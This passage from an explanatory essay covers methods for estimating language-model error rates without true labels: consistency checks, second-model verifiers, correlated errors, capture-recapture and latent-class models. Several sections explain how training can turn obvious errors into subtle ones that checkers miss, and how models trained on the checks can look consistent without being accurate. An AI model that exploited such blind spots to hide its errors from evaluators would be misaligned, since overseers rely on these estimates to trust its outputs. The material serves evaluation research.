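| | Pairs with one wrong answer | Pairs with two wrong answers | Wrong answers in 950 | Errors the check proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 60 | 140 (14.7%) | 20 (2.1%) |
| After training | 38 | 20 | 78 (8.2%) | 38 (4.0%) |

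Training nearly halved the errors, but it made some of the remaining ones visible, because some pairs that had been wrong on both wordings were now wrong on only one. Training can also hide errors, since a model that learned to give the same wrong answer to both wordings would bring the minimum down to zero.

The claims in the other 437 pairs could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate on the 950 claims could be anywhere from 4% to 96%. For pairs like these, the lower limit is never above 50% and the upper limit is never below it, so the check alone can't prove that errors became more or less common between two checkpoints, however many violations there are.

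### Consistent forecasts and accurate ones

These checks suit forecasts, since nobody knows the answers yet. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its not happening. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases. GPT-4 violated a harder rule, which links conditional probabilities, by more than the same threshold in 58.8% of cases. Prompting it to consider the opposite question cut the first violation rate to 2.9%, but raised the second to 68.6% and made its answers less consistent across rewordings of the same question.

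*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to ten rules. The researchers measured each violation by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make by trading against the model's forecasts. They compared the violations with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. On questions from prediction websites, violations of one rule about conditional probability had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles. Paleka and colleagues note that stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the link.

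Adjusting forecasts to remove violations of one consistency rule didn't reliably improve accuracy, or consistency with other rules. Even a useless forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks.

More recent results with a stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1, are similar. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared ways of reconciling its forecasts on 1,587 questions. Two methods removed every violation. Moving the forecasts onto a consistent set of values improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while using a language model without further training made it 4.0% worse. The most accurate method used a small model, trained partly on past outcomes, that read the forecaster's reasoning. It improved the score by 9.3% but left between a tenth and a fifth of the violations.

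These results matter for error placement because a developer can train on the checks. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several studies in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. After such training, a low violation rate may show only that the model learned the rules. An evaluator should keep some rules out of training and test the model on those.

### Asking a second model

A model can be consistently wrong, and a different model may then disagree with it. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and a second model, the verifier, read the answer and assign a probability to each piece of text, given what came before. The answer is more likely to be wrong if the verifier gives it a low probability. The verifier's overall uncertainty about what comes next at each point in the answer is another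 signal. A third method, which takes more computation, has the verifier answer the question itself and compares the two answers.

The table gives the chance that each signal scores a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would give 0.5. The figures are averages over pairs in which the verifier's accuracy was more than five points higher than the first model's.

| Task | Verifier's surprise | Verifier's uncertainty | Verifier's own answer differs |
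|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 0.749 | 0.628 | 0.756 |
| Trivia with a source passage | 0.679 | 0.759 | 0.782 |
| Trivia without a passage | 0.761 | 0.737 | 0.789 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.898 |

Whether the verifier has to be the better model depends on the task. On the multiple-choice questions, the accuracy gap between the two models had no clear effect on the surprise signal, and some of the best results came from pairs of similar size but different developers. On trivia, surprise scored 0.78 when the verifier was much more accurate and 0.59 when the gap was small. For one pair whose accuracy differed by a single point, surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.847. On the mathematics questions, there was no significant trend.

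All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and every verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked. Evaluators of a model that has surpassed its raters may have only verifiers that are less accurate than the model, so the experiments did not test the case that matters most to them.

Suppose a new model is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and an older verifier on 25%, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 27.5% of the questions, but the new model would be wrong in only about one in seven of those cases. The disagreement rate is a minimum for the sum of the two error rates (27.5% here, when the true sum is 30%), but we can learn little from it about how the errors divide between the two models.

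### How often models make the same mistake

The arithmetic also assumed that models make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would have given 33%, and 42% of the time on another, where it would have given 13%. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even after controlling for shared developers and designs. Errors in the answer key may account for part of this.

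Agreement on wrong answers can be even higher in specialist subjects. When models failed questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much such a vote is worth. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

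*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli's nine judges from seven model families had a correlation of 0.39 when they labelled how one sentence relates to another, so they were worth 2.2 independent votes. No number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The correct label in this study was the majority view of 100 people, and people often disagree on this task, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

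Agreement between models is more informative when many different wrong answers are possible. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve each problem separately. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of 500 mathematics problems, 3.0% of the specialist science questions in GPQA, and 14.3% of general questions with ten options. Liu calls this rate the shared-error floor, because no signal based on agreement can detect those errors.

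The floor is the chance that all the models are wrong, multiplied by the chance that they then all give the same misconception as their answer. If four models are all wrong on 20% of questions, and each wrong answer has a 60% chance of being the common misconception, the floor is 0.2 × 0.6⁴, or 2.6%. If training on similar raters raised the 60% to 90%, the floor would rise to 13%, even though each model would be wrong just as often. Liu's models weren't trained to persuade the same raters, so the floors measured on them may underestimate the floor for misleading errors.

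### Estimating the errors nobody found

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate what both missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If few fish in the second batch have marks, the lake must hold many more than they caught. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish entering a Danish fjord. People have since applied it to faults in software, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018).

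Suppose two checkers read the same model output separately. One finds 30 errors and the other 24, with 12 in common. The second checker found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If that checker finds 40% of all errors, the 24 errors imply a total of 60. In general,

total = (first checker's finds × second checker's finds) / finds in common.

Together they found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different errors, so about 18 remain unseen. With counts this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to the mid-70s. Webster and Kemp also show that widely used versions of the estimate are often too low.

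The evaluator has to confirm that the reported errors are real. Suppose six of the errors that only the first checker reported and four that only the second reported were false alarms. Without them, the formula gives 24 × 20 / 12 = 40 errors, not 60. False alarms inflate the estimate because two checkers seldom report the same one.

Shared blind spots have the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. If the output contained another 40 errors that neither checker could recognise, the counts would still be 30, 24 and 12. The estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100.

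Errors can cause trouble even when checkers sometimes catch them. If each checker catches 80% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, checkers will catch a smaller share of errors as training replaces obvious errors with subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Found by each checker | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 50 | 85 | 64.5 | 112 | 150 |
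| After training | 25 | 150 | 35 | 17.5 | 70 | 175 |

The estimate falls by more than a third while the number of errors rises. It is too low because the two checkers tend to find the same errors, even though neither influenced the other. An evaluator who relied on the estimate would miss the change that the error-placement test looks for.

Two checkers can't reveal this problem. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that testing whether two sources are independent requires a third. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources and warns that positive dependence makes the estimate too low. A third checker with different training might find some of the subtle errors and show that the first two missed them. If all three miss the same errors, their counts can't reveal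 those errors.

### Estimating accuracy from votes alone

Latent-class models generalise this reasoning. They treat the truth of each claim as a hidden variable and look for the error rates that best explain the pattern of votes. The best-known version, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, needs several checkers. It can start with the majority votes as provisional answers. It then estimates how often each checker disagrees with those answers, recomputes them with more weight on the more reliable checkers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

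In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two checkers can be enough if they both examine two groups with different error rates. The six unknowns are each checker's catch rate and false-alarm rate and each group's error rate. In each group, the evaluator counts the claims that both checkers reject, only the first rejects, only the second rejects, and neither rejects. These counts give three independent proportions per group, or six in all, which is enough to solve for the unknowns.

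An evaluator could use the two checkpoints as the two groups and estimate an error rate for each without any true labels. But the method assumes that each checker is equally accurate in both groups. If training made errors harder to spot, the checkers would catch a smaller share of them at the later checkpoint, and the equations would lead the evaluator to attribute that drop to something else.

Both methods also assume that checkers make mistakes independently of one another, given whether the claim is true. If every checker approves a false claim, the methods treat the agreement as strong evidence that the claim is true and raise their estimates of the checkers' accuracy. The votes would fit equally well if every label were reversed and the checkers were mostly wrong. The evaluator therefore also has to assume that the checkers do better than guessing, but they do worse than guessing on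 claims in a blind spot.

Kohli tested how much these methods help with correlated judges. On a sentence-labelling task, the majority vote of a nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error rates should have been right on about 94%. Across four datasets, established methods, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges, even when they had access to the correct labels. Models that allow for some correlation do better, and Kohli cites one that reduced errors by up to 25%, but they still need some information about which mistakes the judges share. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of true labels needed by more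 than half.

### What can replace the missing labels

The error-placement test needs the error rate on uncheckable claims at both checkpoints. If their rules are sound, consistency checks can put a lower limit on this rate without assuming anything about how errors arise. In the example with 475 pairs, they raise that limit from zero to 4%. They can show that a model makes mistakes even when the rater almost always approves its output, but they can't determine the error rate itself.

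Capture-recapture and latent-class models can estimate the error rate without true labels when errors are scattered and the checkers find them for different reasons. Training that selects for errors that escape notice breaks that condition. The evaluator can measure how far off the estimates are by running the same checkers on constructed tasks or on claims that experts have settled, where the true number of errors is known. In the table of obvious and subtle errors, the true total is 1.3 times the estimate before training and 2.5 times the estimate after it. Each checkpoint therefore needs its own correction, and a correction measured on claims that experts can settle may be too small for claims they can't.

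Disagreement between models is most useful for deciding what experts should read. In the example, the new model and its older verifier disagree on 27.5% of the claims, and those claims contain three-quarters of the new model's errors. Experts should check those claims and a random sample of the rest, which contain the errors that both models make.

None of these methods can detect an error that is both consistent and shared. Suppose raters and textbooks commonly misexplain what a statistical test shows, and a model learns the same misexplanation. It gives the same account however the evaluator words the question, so it breaks no consistency rule, and other models trained on the same textbooks agree with it. Both checkers pass the claim, so it adds nothing to the counts for capture–recapture, and a latent-class model labels it true. Every answer and vote would be the same if the explanation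 were correct, so this evidence can't distinguish the two cases. Moya and colleagues' training record can't reveal which accepted responses are wrong for the same reason. Distinguishing them takes something that depends on the truth of the claim, such as a proof, a new measurement or an expert who doesn't share the misconception.
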